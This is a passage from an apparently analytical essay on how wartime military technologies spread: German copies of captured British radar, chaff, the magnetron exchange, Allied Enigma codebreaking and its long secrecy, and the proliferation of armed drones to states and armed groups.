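| Fielding, fighter radar | First Berlin sets for night fighters enter service (April 1945) | 26 months |

German engineers understood the wreckage quickly because they knew the field. Bernard Lovell, who led the H2S team, recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that he later asked one of the men sent to collect it whether it had surprised him. "Not particularly," the man replied. The wreck mostly changed the minds of officials. On January 15 the air ministry had declared the closing of the microwave laboratories irrevocable, but by February 22 a committee with far-reaching powers was meeting to exploit the find.

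*The German Wartime Struggle to catch up with Allied Power Magnetron Technology* (Bauer, 2009) draws mainly on that committee's minutes. The committee decided to copy the British set part for part, so that salvaged British components would fit the German copies. By late June a first set, made mostly from British parts, had flown. It worked badly, with a range of only 6 kilometres in early tests, but by October one of the later copies had a range of 60 to 70 kilometres.

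The engineers built Naxos in a hurry, reusing amplifiers from an obsolete identification system. It showed the direction of a bomber's radar signals but not the bomber's distance. The navy had five sets by May 1943, apparently for trials, and the air force had 450 of the main aircraft version operating by January 1945. Sources disagree about how much harm it did. Bauer calls it a deadly threat to Allied aircraft. A British officer who analysed bomber losses found that they had fallen from 4 to 2 percent of sorties while Naxos was in use, but the bombers had also received a new display that warned of approaching fighters. A German crew that landed in England by mistake in July 1944 said that Naxos was useful for early warning but not for homing in on a single aircraft. The date a countermeasure was first used is therefore a poor guide to when, or whether, it began to matter.

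Fielding the radar was the slowest step because it depended on factories. In September 1943 bombing destroyed the works that made most of the magnetrons, and Telefunken could make only about five replacements a month. Good magnets, detector diodes and test equipment were all scarce. Berlin A was half the size of H2S and performed as well as the direct copies, but by autumn 1944 the air force had little use for a bombing aid. Bauer estimates that the Germans built about 500 and perhaps 100 were working when the war ended. Only about 25 of the fighter sets saw service.

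Bauer insists that bombing and a shortage of engineers held Germany back, not a lack of skill among the engineers it had. The minutes support him, though they record the committee's own view of its work. They also show that industry, universities and the armed forces cooperated closely once they had a captured radar, which qualifies the Pentagon study's account of German disorganisation. Disorganisation better explains why Germany had no microwave radar in 1942 than why it had so few sets in 1945.

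The Germans were also copying an older radar. Allied bombers began using 3-centimetre sets in late 1943, while the Germans were still learning to make 9-centimetre ones. The Centre for German Communication and related Technology, a Dutch foundation that Bauer chaired, finds that German engineers understood a captured American 3-centimetre set well, but that their overstretched industry got little practical benefit from it. Germany finished the war with about three prototypes.

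The British designers' forecast of two years was close for the fighter radar but seven months too long for the ground-mapping radar. Germany was being bombed throughout, so a country with the same skills and safe factories would probably have taken less time with both.

### Foil that both sides kept back

The countermeasure Window was much easier to copy. Aircraft dropped strips of aluminium foil to fill enemy radar screens with false echoes. According to the Encyclopedia of Invisibility's *Chaff*, researchers in Britain, Germany, Japan and the United States developed the idea independently.

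The British had foil strips that could confuse radar by late 1941 and planned to use them in May 1942, but held them back for fear that German bombers would use them against British radar. Even after new British sets arrived that could work despite the foil, the chiefs of staff objected to using it before the invasion of Sicily, in case the German air force turned it against the landings. Churchill approved its use on July 15, 1943, and on July 24 bombers dropped it over Hamburg, where searchlights swung about wildly and the guns fired blind.

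Germany had reasoned the same way. The RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window* notes that the Germans had considered foil but dropped the idea because it would have given the RAF an effective tool. They even banned research into the properties of their own version, Düppel, for fear that the research would lead to its use.

The ban can't have been complete, because work on a remedy began before the Hamburg raid. *Düppel considerations*, by the Centre for German Communication and related Technology, dates a call for immediate work on remedies by a section of the air ministry to October 1942. In January 1943 a test station recommended a remedy that picked out aircraft by their speed, since foil only drifts. Engineers demonstrated it on August 10, seventeen days after bombers first dropped foil on Hamburg, and by the end of the year they had modified some 1,500 gun-laying radars. If the Germans had studied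 foil freely from 1941, they might have had the remedy in place before the raid, but this is a guess.

Measuring the diffusion lag from Window's first combat use would therefore be misleading, because both sides already had the idea and were holding it back. Fear of imitation had led the British to delay using a cheap and effective device for fourteen months. That fear eased as the danger from German bombers shrank. German raids on Britain had been few and mostly ineffective since May 1941, and Smithsonian Magazine's *Fred Whipple Figured Out How to Hide Airplanes From Enemy Radar* (2023) likewise links the decision to use Window to growing Allied air superiority. Restraint based on what an enemy might do in return has a longer history with other weapons.

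### The gift of the magnetron

By then Britain had deliberately shared its best radar secret, the magnetron, with the United States, which was still neutral. In September 1940 Tizard led a mission that showed the device to American scientists, who had been looking for a strong microwave source and had found none. Bell Laboratories soon put it into production, and Bush's committee set up the Radiation Laboratory at MIT to build radars around it. By December, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a primitive set was being tested on a campus rooftop. At its peak in 1945 the Radiation Laboratory employed 3,500 people and spent almost $4 million a month. It developed more than 100 radar systems, and industry produced $1.5 billion worth of equipment from its designs.

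Along with the hardware, the mission's members brought advice, urging the Americans to concentrate on microwaves and to create one large laboratory staffed mainly by civilians, as Britain had done. The US Navy built British methods into its radar training, including the numbering of incoming raids and a standard vocabulary for directing fighters. The Germans who stripped the wreck near Rotterdam, by contrast, had to learn from broken parts and from questioning prisoners.

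Yet the gift did not produce the first useful sets much sooner than capture did. American submarines received microwave radar in large numbers in 1942, about two years after the mission, while Germany delivered its first 35 copies 17 months after the crash. The comparison is not quite fair to the Americans, because the Germans had a complete radar to imitate and the Americans had only its central component. The more important difference was in scale and variety. Germany built one family of sets under bombardment, while the United States built dozens for ships, aircraft and guns.

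Germany shared less freely with Japan because it doubted that Japan would win and feared that anything it passed on would fall into Allied hands. From late 1943 it told the Japanese mainly what it thought the Allies already knew. Japan did get full specifications for one good German radar, the Würzburg, and had built three by the end of the war, one of which was in experimental operation.

Some forces also had radar before they could use it effectively. On December 7, 1941, operators of an American-designed set on Oahu picked up the Japanese aircraft heading for Pearl Harbor and tracked them for almost half an hour. The officer at the information centre, who had stood one previous watch, took them for American bombers, and the centre had no staff to direct fighters in any case. The next year the US Navy suffered heavy losses in five night battles around Guadalcanal, although it had better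 radar than the Japanese and had it on more ships. In January 1943, two years and eight months after receiving its first production radar, the navy settled on a remedy, a room on each warship where a trained crew combined reports from radar and every other source.

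## Codebreaking: rapid progress that stayed secret

Britain and the United States worked about as urgently on codebreaking as on radar during the Second World War, but almost none of what they learned spread beyond the people they chose to teach. Japan's navy, for example, misread the battle off Cape Matapan because Britain had kept its codebreaking secret.

### What a bombe did

German forces enciphered most of their operational radio messages on Enigma, a machine with a keyboard, a set of wired wheels called rotors and a panel of lamps. Each keystroke sent a current through a plugboard, which swapped letters in pairs, then through three rotors to a reflector and back, lighting the lamp for the cipher letter. The rotors turned as the clerk typed, so the same letter could come out differently each time. Clerks changed the settings daily from a printed list and chose a new starting position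 for each message. A recipient who knew the settings could decipher the message.

The Enigma machine's three rotors had 26 positions each, giving 17,576 starting positions. A clerk chose the three from a box of five and could put them in any order, which multiplied that by 60, to about a million. The clerk could also wire the plugboard, with the usual ten cables, in about 150 trillion ways. Nobody could try every combination, so codebreakers needed a way to rule out rotor positions without knowing the plugboard wiring.

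*Solving the Enigma* (Wilcox, 2024), a history published by the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes how Polish mathematicians found such a test. Marian Rejewski, hired by the Polish cipher bureau in 1932, worked out the rotor wiring with help from documents that a German official had sold to the French. At the time, German clerks enciphered each message's three-letter starting position twice, so the first and fourth cipher letters stood for the same letter. Rejewski's bomba of 1938 linked several copies of Enigma and ran through the positions to find those that could have produced the day's repetitions. Six of these machines, one for each order of the three rotors, produced an answer within two hours.

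Alan Turing, a Cambridge mathematician, worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. He saw that the Germans could easily stop repeating the starting position, so he designed a machine, the bombe, that relied on guesses about a message's text instead. A codebreaker guessed that a stretch of cipher stood for a particular German phrase. The bombe tested an assumption about the plugboard, for example that it joined G to A. Since the codebreakers knew how the rotors were wired, that assumption fixed the partners of other letters in the phrase, and those fixed still others. If the chain led back to G with a partner other than A, the assumption was false. If no partner for G worked, the machine moved to the next rotor position. Otherwise it stopped, and the operator noted the setting for checking.

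Turing's colleague Gordon Welchman added a "diagonal board" to the bombe, which used the fact that a plugboard connecting G to A also connects A to G. This gave the machine more chances to find a contradiction and cut the number of positions it couldn't rule out from thousands to a few. According to Crypto Museum's *Bombe*, the first bombe reached Bletchley on March 18, 1940, and the first with a diagonal board arrived on August 8.

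### The handover of July 1939

Britain could not have built the bombe so quickly without Polish help. At the end of 1938 the Germans gave clerks two more rotors to choose from, which raised the number of possible rotor orders from 6 to 60. The Poles could not build ten times as many machines. On July 25 and 26, 1939, with a German invasion looming, they showed French and British visitors their copies of Enigma and the bomba. Until then they had kept their success secret even from France, which had given them the German documents.

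British codebreakers had been stuck on how Enigma's plugboard was wired to its rotors. The wiring ran in alphabetical order. One codebreaker had suggested this, but colleagues laughed and never tested the idea. Tony Comer, a former historian of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, tells the story in RUSI's *Poland’s Decisive Role in Cracking Enigma and Transforming the UK’s SIGINT Operations*, and sees no reason to think the British would ever have found the answer alone.

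The French had known about Enigma for almost ten years. Foucrier (2023), working from French military archives, found that their codebreakers had quickly concluded it was unbreakable. France began reading Enigma messages only in January 1940, after Polish mathematicians had fled there, and did so until its defeat that June. The French had held the same purchased documents as the Poles, so the documents were evidently of little help without people who knew how to use them.

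### Changes the Germans made without knowing

The Germans kept changing Enigma and its procedures without learning that anyone was reading its messages. Crypto Museum and Wilcox give dates for the main changes and for the codebreakers' responses.

| German change | Answer | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| October 1936: more plugboard cables | Polish catalogue covering 105,456 rotor settings | Over a year |
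| September 1938: new procedure for starting positions | The bomba, and perforated sheets for comparing messages by hand | Under four months |
| End of 1938: two more rotors | Handover to allies, who cut new sheets | About a year |
| May 1940: starting position no longer repeated | British bombes, already designed for this; first diagonal board in August | Three months |
| February 1942: fourth rotor for U-boats | Captured codebooks and a German procedural mistake | Ten months |
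| March 1943: new weather code for U-boats | Another captured codebook | Nine days |

The answers did not get steadily faster. The quickest depended on a codebook from U-559, a submarine the British forced to the surface in October 1942. Two British sailors drowned while removing documents and equipment from it. The three-month answer was quick because Turing, in the first year of the war, had foreseen the change.

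The fourth rotor caused the longest wartime gap. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, suspected that the Allies were reading his messages, but he could not replace Enigma because his submarines had to communicate with the rest of the navy. He added a rotor that clerks could set to a neutral position, which made the machine work like the older model. In December 1941 a U-boat mistakenly sent the same message with the rotor in neutral and out of it, and Bletchley deduced the rotor's wiring from the two versions. A year later its codebreakers discovered that U-boats used the neutral position for weather reports, because the shore stations had only three-rotor machines. So they could find the three-rotor settings as before and then try the fourth rotor's 26 positions.

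Britain had promised the Americans a four-rotor bombe by August or September 1942 and could not deliver it. On September 4 the US Navy approved its own, to be built by the National Cash Register Company in Dayton, Ohio. Dayton Codebreakers' *By the Numbers* reports that the company's electrical research staff grew from 17 people in August 1942 to 800 the following May. A prototype made its first successful run on May 28, 1943, less than nine months after approval, and from September the factory shipped four machines a week to Washington. Sources disagree about the total by the end of the year, with Wilcox counting 77 in continuous use and Crypto Museum reporting 120 installed. In early 1943 U-boat messages usually took about 36 hours to read, and sometimes ten days. By the spring of 1944 finding the day's settings took 12 hours on average.

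Most of this was fast engineering that built on a peacetime discovery, as with penicillin. The war also supplied material that no peacetime laboratory could have had, including huge numbers of enemy messages, mistakes by careless clerks and captured codebooks.

### Colossus

The German high command sent its most important messages by teleprinter, encrypted with the Lorenz cipher machine, which was more complex than Enigma. Cipher Machines and Cryptology's *The Colossus Computer* describes how British codebreakers attacked it. They found slight statistical biases in the apparently random stream that the machine mixed with each message. Exploiting these biases by hand was too slow, and a partly mechanical device that began work in June 1943 had technical problems.

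Tommy Flowers, a Post Office engineer, led a team that built Colossus, an electronic machine with about 1,500 vacuum tubes, which operators programmed with switches and plugs. It was working by mid-January 1944. An improved version, five times faster, followed in June, and Bletchley had ten Colossus machines by the end of the war. Colossus played no part in breaking Enigma, though it is often credited with doing so.

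### Why Germany never found out

An enemy can detect a radar's signals or recover a set from a crashed aircraft. Codebreaking leaves neither clue, because intercepting a message doesn't alter it, but commanders could reveal it by acting on what they read. Before acting, the British therefore gave the Germans another explanation, usually by flying a reconnaissance aircraft over a target that decrypted messages had already located. After boarding U-110 in May 1941, within sight of some of its crew, they persuaded the survivors that the submarine had sunk before anyone boarded it.

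Radar also served as a cover for codebreaking. In a once-secret review of F.W. Winterbotham's *The Ultra Secret*, Louis Tordella, long the NSA's deputy director, wrote that radar plausibly explained how British fighters met German raids in 1940. The explanation fooled the Germans and most of the English.

Germany's own experts also helped keep the Allied codebreaking secret. When Dönitz asked whether the Allies could read Enigma, they told him that this was impossible and blamed direction-finding, aircraft or a traitor. StrategyPage's *Book Review* of a history of the two sides' cipher failures suggests that both found it embarrassing to doubt systems they had spent years building, and that neither let its own codebreakers try to read its messages. Such a test might well have shown that Enigma could be broken, because the Germans were good codebreakers. By June 1940 they could read every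 British military cipher except one, according to RUSI, and they later read the cipher that Allied convoys used.

Thousands of people worked on the American bombes, but few knew what the machines were for. At Dayton, 600 US Navy women wired rotors while the public heard that they were training on tabulating machines. An engineer chose wire in 28 colours so that nobody would connect it with the 26 letters of the alphabet. When the women moved to Washington, an officer told them that talking about their work was treason and that the navy would shoot them for it.

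### A guarded exchange between allies

Four Americans visited Bletchley in early 1941, before the United States entered the war. The British agreed to share their work on Enigma but held some of it back, perhaps because they doubted that the Americans could keep it secret. When the US Navy began work on its own bombe in 1942, Britain's representative in Washington protested that his country had kept its side of the agreement by explaining why it could not read the U-boat traffic. The two sides agreed that Britain would lead in Europe and the Atlantic and the United States in the Pacific, with full cooperation on U-boats.

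Relations with the US Army came closer to collapse. Dermot Turing's *The American Army Bombe* reconstructs the quarrel from declassified files. In July 1942 the Americans, who had said they did not intend to build bombes, accused the British of withholding blueprints. That September William Friedman, the army's chief codebreaker, argued for an American machine, partly because "a few well-placed bombs" on three buildings in England could end all Enigma work. Bell Laboratories built one from telephone relays, which were easier to adapt to new problems than spinning drums. The British were angry when they learned of it afterwards.

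When Alan Turing came to the United States that winter, the army refused to let him into Bell Laboratories, at first citing a secret speech scrambler there. The objection reportedly came from General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff. The British hinted that they might cut the Americans off, and within two days the obstacles disappeared. Turing saw the scrambler on February 5, 1943.

Dermot Turing thinks the Americans were really protecting the idea of a flexible, digital codebreaking machine. That would explain their caution, but it does not appear in the files. They may instead have been embarrassed at having built a bombe after saying they would not, which would explain the caution about as well. In an agreement of May 17, 1943, the U.S. War Department (1943) and Bletchley called secrecy "a matter of great concern to both countries". After that the exchange worked, and Bletchley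 came to direct most of the army machine's tasks.

### Silence until 1974

The codebreaking stayed secret for almost thirty years after the war. Thin Pinstriped Line's *Sir Winston Churchill and the 1960s Ultra Security Breach* (2025) quotes guidance that Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee wrote for official historians in 1948. The guidance gave two main reasons for silence: future enemies would protect their messages better if they knew about the codebreaking, and the Germans and Japanese must not have an excuse for their defeat. When officials discovered in 1963 that archive staff without clearance had handled some of Churchill's wartime papers containing decrypts, they quietly took the papers away.

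Some enemies kept using Enigma after the war. The East German police in Berlin used it into the 1950s, mainly to report fires and minor arrests, and American codebreakers read their messages, according to Station HYPO's *The Last Days of the Enigma* (2025), a reprinted NSA history. The codebreakers last ran a bombe in 1956.

A former RAF officer, F. W. Winterbotham, made the codebreaking famous with *The Ultra Secret* in 1974. *The German Enigma Cipher Machine* notes that the journalist Malcolm Muggeridge had mentioned it in his memoirs a year earlier, and that a French intelligence officer had also published an account. Still, the historian Harold Deutsch was astonished at how little anyone had speculated about it before then. Tordella, reviewing Winterbotham's book, feared that foreign governments could now accurately judge Anglo-American skill and would replace ciphers that the NSA was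 still reading.

### Did Britain sell Enigma to other governments?

A popular explanation for the long silence is that Britain sold captured Enigmas to newly independent states and then read their messages. Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, published an early version in a December 1974 review of Winterbotham's book, but he hedged it with "it seems" and "presumably". ScienceBlogs' *Did the British sell Enigmas to third world countries?* reports a later search for proof. Enigma specialists knew of no source that named the buyers, models or dates, and the only surviving machines they knew of from Africa, the Middle East or South America were 30 in Israel and one from Argentina.

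The Israeli case is the best documented. Ynetnews reports that the new Israeli army accepted 30 Enigmas from Britain around 1948 and converted them to Hebrew. A mathematician who had worked with Turing then asked a student whether he had heard of the Trojan horse, and the army withdrew the machines before using them. Winer's *Coded right to left* reports that a Jerusalem museum has displayed a converted machine. But Ynetnews says only that Britain "probably" meant to eavesdrop, and it gets parts of the wartime history wrong.

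ScienceBlogs also doubts that Britain could still have read Enigma after dismantling its bombes. That objection is weak, since the Americans kept theirs running and Britain stored some of its own. The idea of supplying cipher machines in order to read their users' messages is not far-fetched either. For decades the CIA and West German intelligence read the messages of governments that had bought deliberately weakened machines from a Swiss firm, Crypto AG. Britain very likely supplied some Enigmas to Israel, but there is no good evidence of a wider programme, and the 1948 guidance does not mention one.

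### What outsiders can see, obtain or be taught

Radar spread because Japan saw it work, Germany recovered a set from a wreck and Britain taught the Americans. Codebreaking spread almost entirely through teaching, first by the Poles and then between Britain and the United States. Combat use spreads a technique to outsiders only if they can see it working, get hold of it or be taught it. The French experience shows that getting hold of part of a technique may not be enough.

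Secrecy doesn't prevent independent discovery, though, as the German successes against British ciphers show. It also can't stop people from using general ideas in later work. Alan Turing designed a computer in 1945, and officers from the Dayton programme helped found a firm whose work led to Control Data, a major computer maker.

Much military AI is probably as hard for an enemy to detect as the bombes were. AI decision support, like software that sorts intercepted calls or satellite images, runs on an army's own computers, and a strike looks the same from the ground whether software or an officer proposed the target. An enemy can suspect such software from the pace of attacks, much as Dönitz grew suspicious when his submarines stopped finding convoys, but may settle on a different explanation. Drone guidance software is much easier to detect, because drones crash on enemy ground with their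 cameras and processors aboard, and soldiers can watch whether they keep flying straight after jamming cuts the link. But a wreck may not reveal the training images or the engineering that made the software work.

Military AI is harder to keep secret than Bletchley's work was in one respect, because private companies build much of the software and have reasons to advertise it to customers and investors, even if an army would rather hide it. If they don't advertise it, the public may learn of a system long after its first use, as when Winterbotham's book came out 34 years after the first bombe reached Bletchley.

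## Armed drones: how fast they reached other states and armed groups

Armed drones spread under nearly the opposite conditions to codebreaking, because their users publish footage of strikes and manufacturers want foreign customers. Several organisations count the states and armed groups that use them, so drones are the best-measured test of the claim that wartime use speeds the spread of military AI. But nearly all the drones in those counts had a human pilot or flew a course set before launch. AI terminal guidance came later and spreads under different constraints.

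### Two theories of why weapons spread slowly

The political scientist Michael Horowitz set out the theory of adoption capacity in a 2010 book. According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, he argues that once states know about an innovation, its spread depends mostly on its cost (financial intensity) and on a force's capacity to change how it trains, organises and thinks about its job (organisational capital).

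The cost of a military innovation and the reorganisation it requires can vary separately. Nuclear weapons cost a great deal but require little reorganisation, so they widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else. Aircraft carriers require both heavy spending and major reorganisation, and most navies gave up on them and bought submarines and anti-ship missiles. Suicide bombing costs little, but it requires a group to change how it works. Al-Qaeda adopted it, while older groups that had succeeded with other methods, such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, did not.

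*The Proliferation of Drone Warfare*, in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, applied the theory to drones during Barack Obama's presidency. Drones were cheaper than other aircraft, and most armed forces already saw fighting terrorists as a central task, so drones would fit in easily. Training needs would slow adoption, but a sponsor such as Iran could train armed groups. The theory therefore predicts quick adoption wherever someone lowers the cost and provides the training.

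In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare* (2016), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli doubted that the hardware itself spreads easily. They argued that to build an advanced weapon, a country needs laboratories, test sites and experience that it can't easily borrow from other fields, and that it also needs the right organisation and infrastructure to use the weapon. The Gillis examined surveillance drones, unmanned combat aircraft and loitering munitions, which circle an area and then crash into a target. They found that the United States, Britain, Germany and France had all struggled to produce or adopt such systems, and concluded that fears about the spread of drone warfare were greatly exaggerated. In an earlier draft, whose conclusion the law professor Kenneth Anderson printed in *Readings* (2014), they judged that drone warfare was "unlikely to spread quickly and easily", at least in the short term.

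Both theories treat organisation as an obstacle, but only the Gillis consider manufacturing a high barrier in itself. To measure organisation, Horowitz used a terrorist group's age as a sign of how rigid it was, while the Gillis, writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, argued that its size would be a better sign. The choice of measure matters because organisational capital is hard to observe before a group succeeds or fails, and a theory with a loosely measured cause can explain almost any result afterwards.

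### American Predators

The United States carried out its first armed drone strike in Afghanistan in November 2001, according to *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026) by the British campaign group Drone Wars UK. The group tracks medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drones, which are large reusable aircraft that can stay over an area for hours. Palestinians began reporting strikes by Israeli drones in 2004. Britain followed in May 2008 with aircraft bought from the United States. The earliest strike the group dates for any other state was in September 2015, when Pakistan used a drone apparently based on a Chinese model. Iraq followed that December, and Iran and Turkey in 2016.

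So it took almost fourteen years for a fourth country to use a weapon that had been widely covered in the news. The Gillis' first hurdle explains part of the delay. India worked on an armed drone of this class for more than a decade before giving up in January 2024, and Indonesia cancelled its own after at least seven years. Both then had to rely on foreign suppliers.

American policy also held back the spread. Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 agreement, members normally refuse to export missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The United States loosened its reading of the rule in July 2020, but CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) finds that the country has still rarely exported armed drones. Some of its allies were also slow to acquire them. Italy had flown unarmed Predators since 2005 and in 2015 got American approval to buy armed Reapers,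 but budget problems and political opposition delayed them until late 2023.

China then began selling armed drones to governments that the United States would not supply. In *Who's prone to drone*, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) tracked which countries sought and obtained armed drones from 1994 to 2019. Until 2010, it made no difference whether a country was a democracy. From 2011, non-democracies became significantly more likely to get them, which the researchers attribute to Chinese exports. Countries that bought from China did not need the industry to build the drones themselves. The study also found that governments seeking status were more likely to pursue armed drones, whatever threats they faced.

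Keeping the aircraft flying was harder. A US military report in 2019 suggested that crashes and maintenance problems had left Iraq with one working Chinese CH-4. Jordan reportedly disliked its six and offered them for sale. States that owned drones did not necessarily use them much. According to Schwartz, Chin and Bartos, American operations caused the vast majority of deaths from drone strikes between 2009 and 2018, but only 16 percent in 2021. The Gillis' forecast therefore held up well for several years, although this was partly because of export policy.

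### Turkey's TB2

The Turkish army received its first six Bayraktar TB2 drones in March 2016 and was using them against the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, by September. Ukraine received some in 2019, and Qatar had them in service in 2020. Azerbaijan ordered TB2s in June 2020 and used them that autumn, four years after Turkey's first use, to destroy Armenian forces in the war over Nagorno-Karabakh. Drone Wars UK suspects that Turkish contractors flew them, because there was too little time to train Azerbaijani crews.

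Sales then rose sharply. Drone Wars UK's *Proliferation of armed drones continues apace resulting in numerous civilian casualties* counted more than 40 states with large armed drones, 22 of which had obtained them since the start of 2021. The count reached 48 in March 2025, according to Drone Wars UK's *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025), and the group's November 2026 list has 54. Since 2021, 24 states have got their first armed drones from Turkey. The CNAS data also show the shift towards Turkey as a supplier. China, Turkey and the United States made 69 sales of armed military drones between 2018 and September 2023, of which Turkey made 65 percent, China 26 percent and the United States 8 percent.

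Not all of the 54 states have air forces that can wage a drone war. Drone Wars UK thinks Turkmenistan may have bought its TB2s for prestige. Niger received its drones before it had finished the base or trained the image analysts needed to operate them. Contractors probably fly the drones in eastern Libya, and Turkey says the ones in Somalia are its own. At the time of the earlier count, at least six of the 22 newcomers had used their drones in strikes.

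Buying from Turkey nevertheless lowered both the financial and organizational barriers that Horowitz describes. Croatia agreed to pay about $95 million for six TB2s, including weapons, maintenance and training. Germany's order for eight American SeaGuardians, a larger type, came to €1.9 billion. Anderson predicted in 2014 that most countries would buy a modest aircraft and in effect lease the seller's network to operate it. He was right about the arrangement but expected the United States to be the seller. In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare*, Kreuzer reviews his own 2014 study and finds that adoption-capacity theory correctly forecast a limited spread of large strategic drones and wide use of tactical ones. But he had not foreseen who the new exporters would be, or how countermeasures would spread.

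The TB2 kept selling despite its later record in Ukraine. Ukrainian crews used it heavily against Russian columns in the first months of the 2022 invasion, but observers have hardly seen one over the battlefield since that August and have verified the loss of at least eight. Kuwait, Romania, Kenya and Croatia all bought TB2s or took delivery of them afterwards. Ukraine's experience mattered less to many other customers, who were fighting insurgents with little air defence. Drone Wars UK noted in its earlier count that, for the first time, more states had used large armed drones at home (15) than abroad (12).

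### The Shahed and its copies

Iran's Shahed-136 is a one-way attack drone that flies to coordinates set before launch and explodes on impact. Its first combat use is hard to date because Iran and its partners had been using one-way drones for years. In September 2019, for example, the Houthis, the movement that controls much of Yemen, claimed a drone and missile attack on Saudi oil plants that the United States blamed on Iran. Drone Wars UK leaves one-way drones out of its list. The CNAS records include them but stop in September 2023. By then Iran had exported Shahed and Ababil drones to Russia and Tajikistan and to armed groups including Hezbollah, the Houthis and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

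American officials warned in July 2022 that Iran was about to supply Russia with drones. *Drone Warfare* (2026), a self-published analysis whose dates are best treated as approximate, reports that Russia put the Shahed into service that September and was building its own version within eight months. It adds that the United States had a copy, called LUCAS, by 2026, more than three years after the Shahed entered Russian service.

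This gap is the reverse of what the Gillis' first hurdle would suggest, since the United States has far more aerospace engineers. Russia had help from the designer, much as the Americans had Britain's help with the magnetron, and it was fighting a war that used up missiles faster than its factories could replace them. American forces had long preferred small numbers of accurate, expensive weapons. The Pentagon had accepted the case for cheap weapons in principle by August 2023, when it announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Horowitz's emphasis on what a military thinks its job is explains the American delay better than any shortage of skill.

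The Gillis could fairly reply that the loitering munitions they studied search for a target, which is hard to engineer, whereas a basic Shahed hits a fixed point on a map. Iran avoided the industrial difficulty by making a less capable weapon and launching it in large numbers. But that weapon was enough to bombard cities, so their reassurance still looks weak. The two kinds of weapon may also be converging. SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* observes that better guidance and engines are making one-way drones more like short-range missiles.

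### Cheap FPV drones

In Ukraine, units began fitting explosives to FPV drones in 2022. The Australian Army Research Centre puts Ukrainian production at about 5,000 drones from seven companies in 2022 and 4.5 million FPV drones from more than 500 companies in 2025. That is roughly a nine-hundredfold increase, though the two figures do not cover quite the same thing. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Peace Index 2026 Report* (2026) puts deliveries lower, at 2.4 million FPV drones supplied by the state procurement agency in a year. Matlack and Gill, in *Teaching Humans in the Loop*, expect output to reach seven million in 2026.

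This wave counts more than any other against the Gillis' argument that the know-how behind a combat-effective drone can't be borrowed from other fields. Nearly all the know-how behind FPV drones comes from hobby racing and consumer electronics. In 2023, Ukrainian students were assembling the drones from Chinese parts for $350 each, according to Schori Liang's *Ten Lessons from the Russia-Ukraine War* (2025).

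Adopting drones is much harder than acquiring them. Matlack and Gill attribute up to 80 percent of a mission's success to pilot skill, and they call buying drones without training people a half-measure. Kunertova, in *Embracing Drone Diversity*, finds that Western governments have responded to Ukraine with modest organisational changes while their doctrine lags behind. The locations of drone strikes suggest that few armies have yet followed Ukraine's example, although Goxho (2026) argues that Ukraine changed the rules of drone warfare for everyone.

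Recorded drone strikes rose from 364 in 2018 to over 42,000 in 2025, and the Russia–Ukraine war accounts for about four in five recorded strikes since 2018. The Institute for Economics & Peace takes these figures from Armed Conflict Location and Event Data (ACLED), which logs political violence around the world. The data depend on reporting and miss many strikes in intense wars. But Ukraine accounts for only 16.5 percent of recorded deaths from drone strikes, while Palestine accounts for 22 percent of deaths with 2.6 percent of strikes.

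| Wave | First combat use | Lag to later events | Latest count of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Predator | November 2001 | Israeli strikes: about 3 years. British: 6½. Pakistani: almost 14 | 54 states with any large armed drone (Drone Wars UK, November 2026) |
| Turkish TB2 | September 2016 | Use by Azerbaijan: 4 years | 24 states with first armed drones from Turkey since 2021 |
| Iranian Shahed | Before 2022; by Russia in September 2022 | After Russia's first use, Russian production: 8 months. US copy: over 3 years | Russia, Tajikistan and at least three armed groups had Iranian one-way drones by September 2023 (CNAS) |
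| Ukrainian FPV | 2022 | Apparent use by rebels in Mali: at most about 3 years | No dataset separates FPV drones from other small ones |

The lags in adoption seem to be getting shorter, partly because the slow adopters in the recent waves are not yet in the data. Adopters in each wave also benefited from the wave before. Azerbaijan and Russia, for example, had watched two decades of American strikes before they bought armed drones.

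### Armed groups

Islamic State was the first armed group to make small drones a regular weapon. During the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, it used commercial quadcopters to watch Iraqi troops and drop small explosives on them. According to Vision of Humanity's *How drones have shaped the nature of conflict*, six non-state groups carried out drone attacks in 2018, after Islamic State had lost most of its territory. By 2023 the number had risen to 91, and the number of states carrying out drone attacks had risen from 16 to 40.

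ACLED's *What's driving conflict today* (2025) counts 469 non-state groups that attacked with drones at least once in five years. Such groups used drones in far fewer countries, at least 17 in 2025. Myanmar probably accounts for many of the groups, because hundreds of separate militias are fighting the army there. Of the 469 groups, 58 were new in 2025, fewer than the yearly average before then. A group stays in the count after a single attack, so the table below separates groups that kept using drones from those with only one or two known cases.

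| Group | Early armed use | Later record | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic State, Iraq and Syria | 2016 | Regular attacks until it lost its cities | Sustained, then cut short |
| Myanmar resistance | 2021 | Myanmar now third in the world for drone events | Sustained |
| JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel | 2023 | At least 69 strikes in Burkina Faso and Mali | Sustained |
| Colombian armed groups | 2023, one attack | 38 attacks in 2024, 149 in 2025 | Sustained |
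| Jalisco cartel, Mexico | By 2024 | A dedicated drone unit that attacks rival gangs | Sustained |
| Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) | December 2024 | Ten attacks recorded by March 2026 | Becoming sustained |
| Islamic State in Somalia | Early 2025 | Defence of its mountain bases | One campaign |
| Islamic State Sahel Province, in Niger | January 2026, disputed | None | One attack at most |

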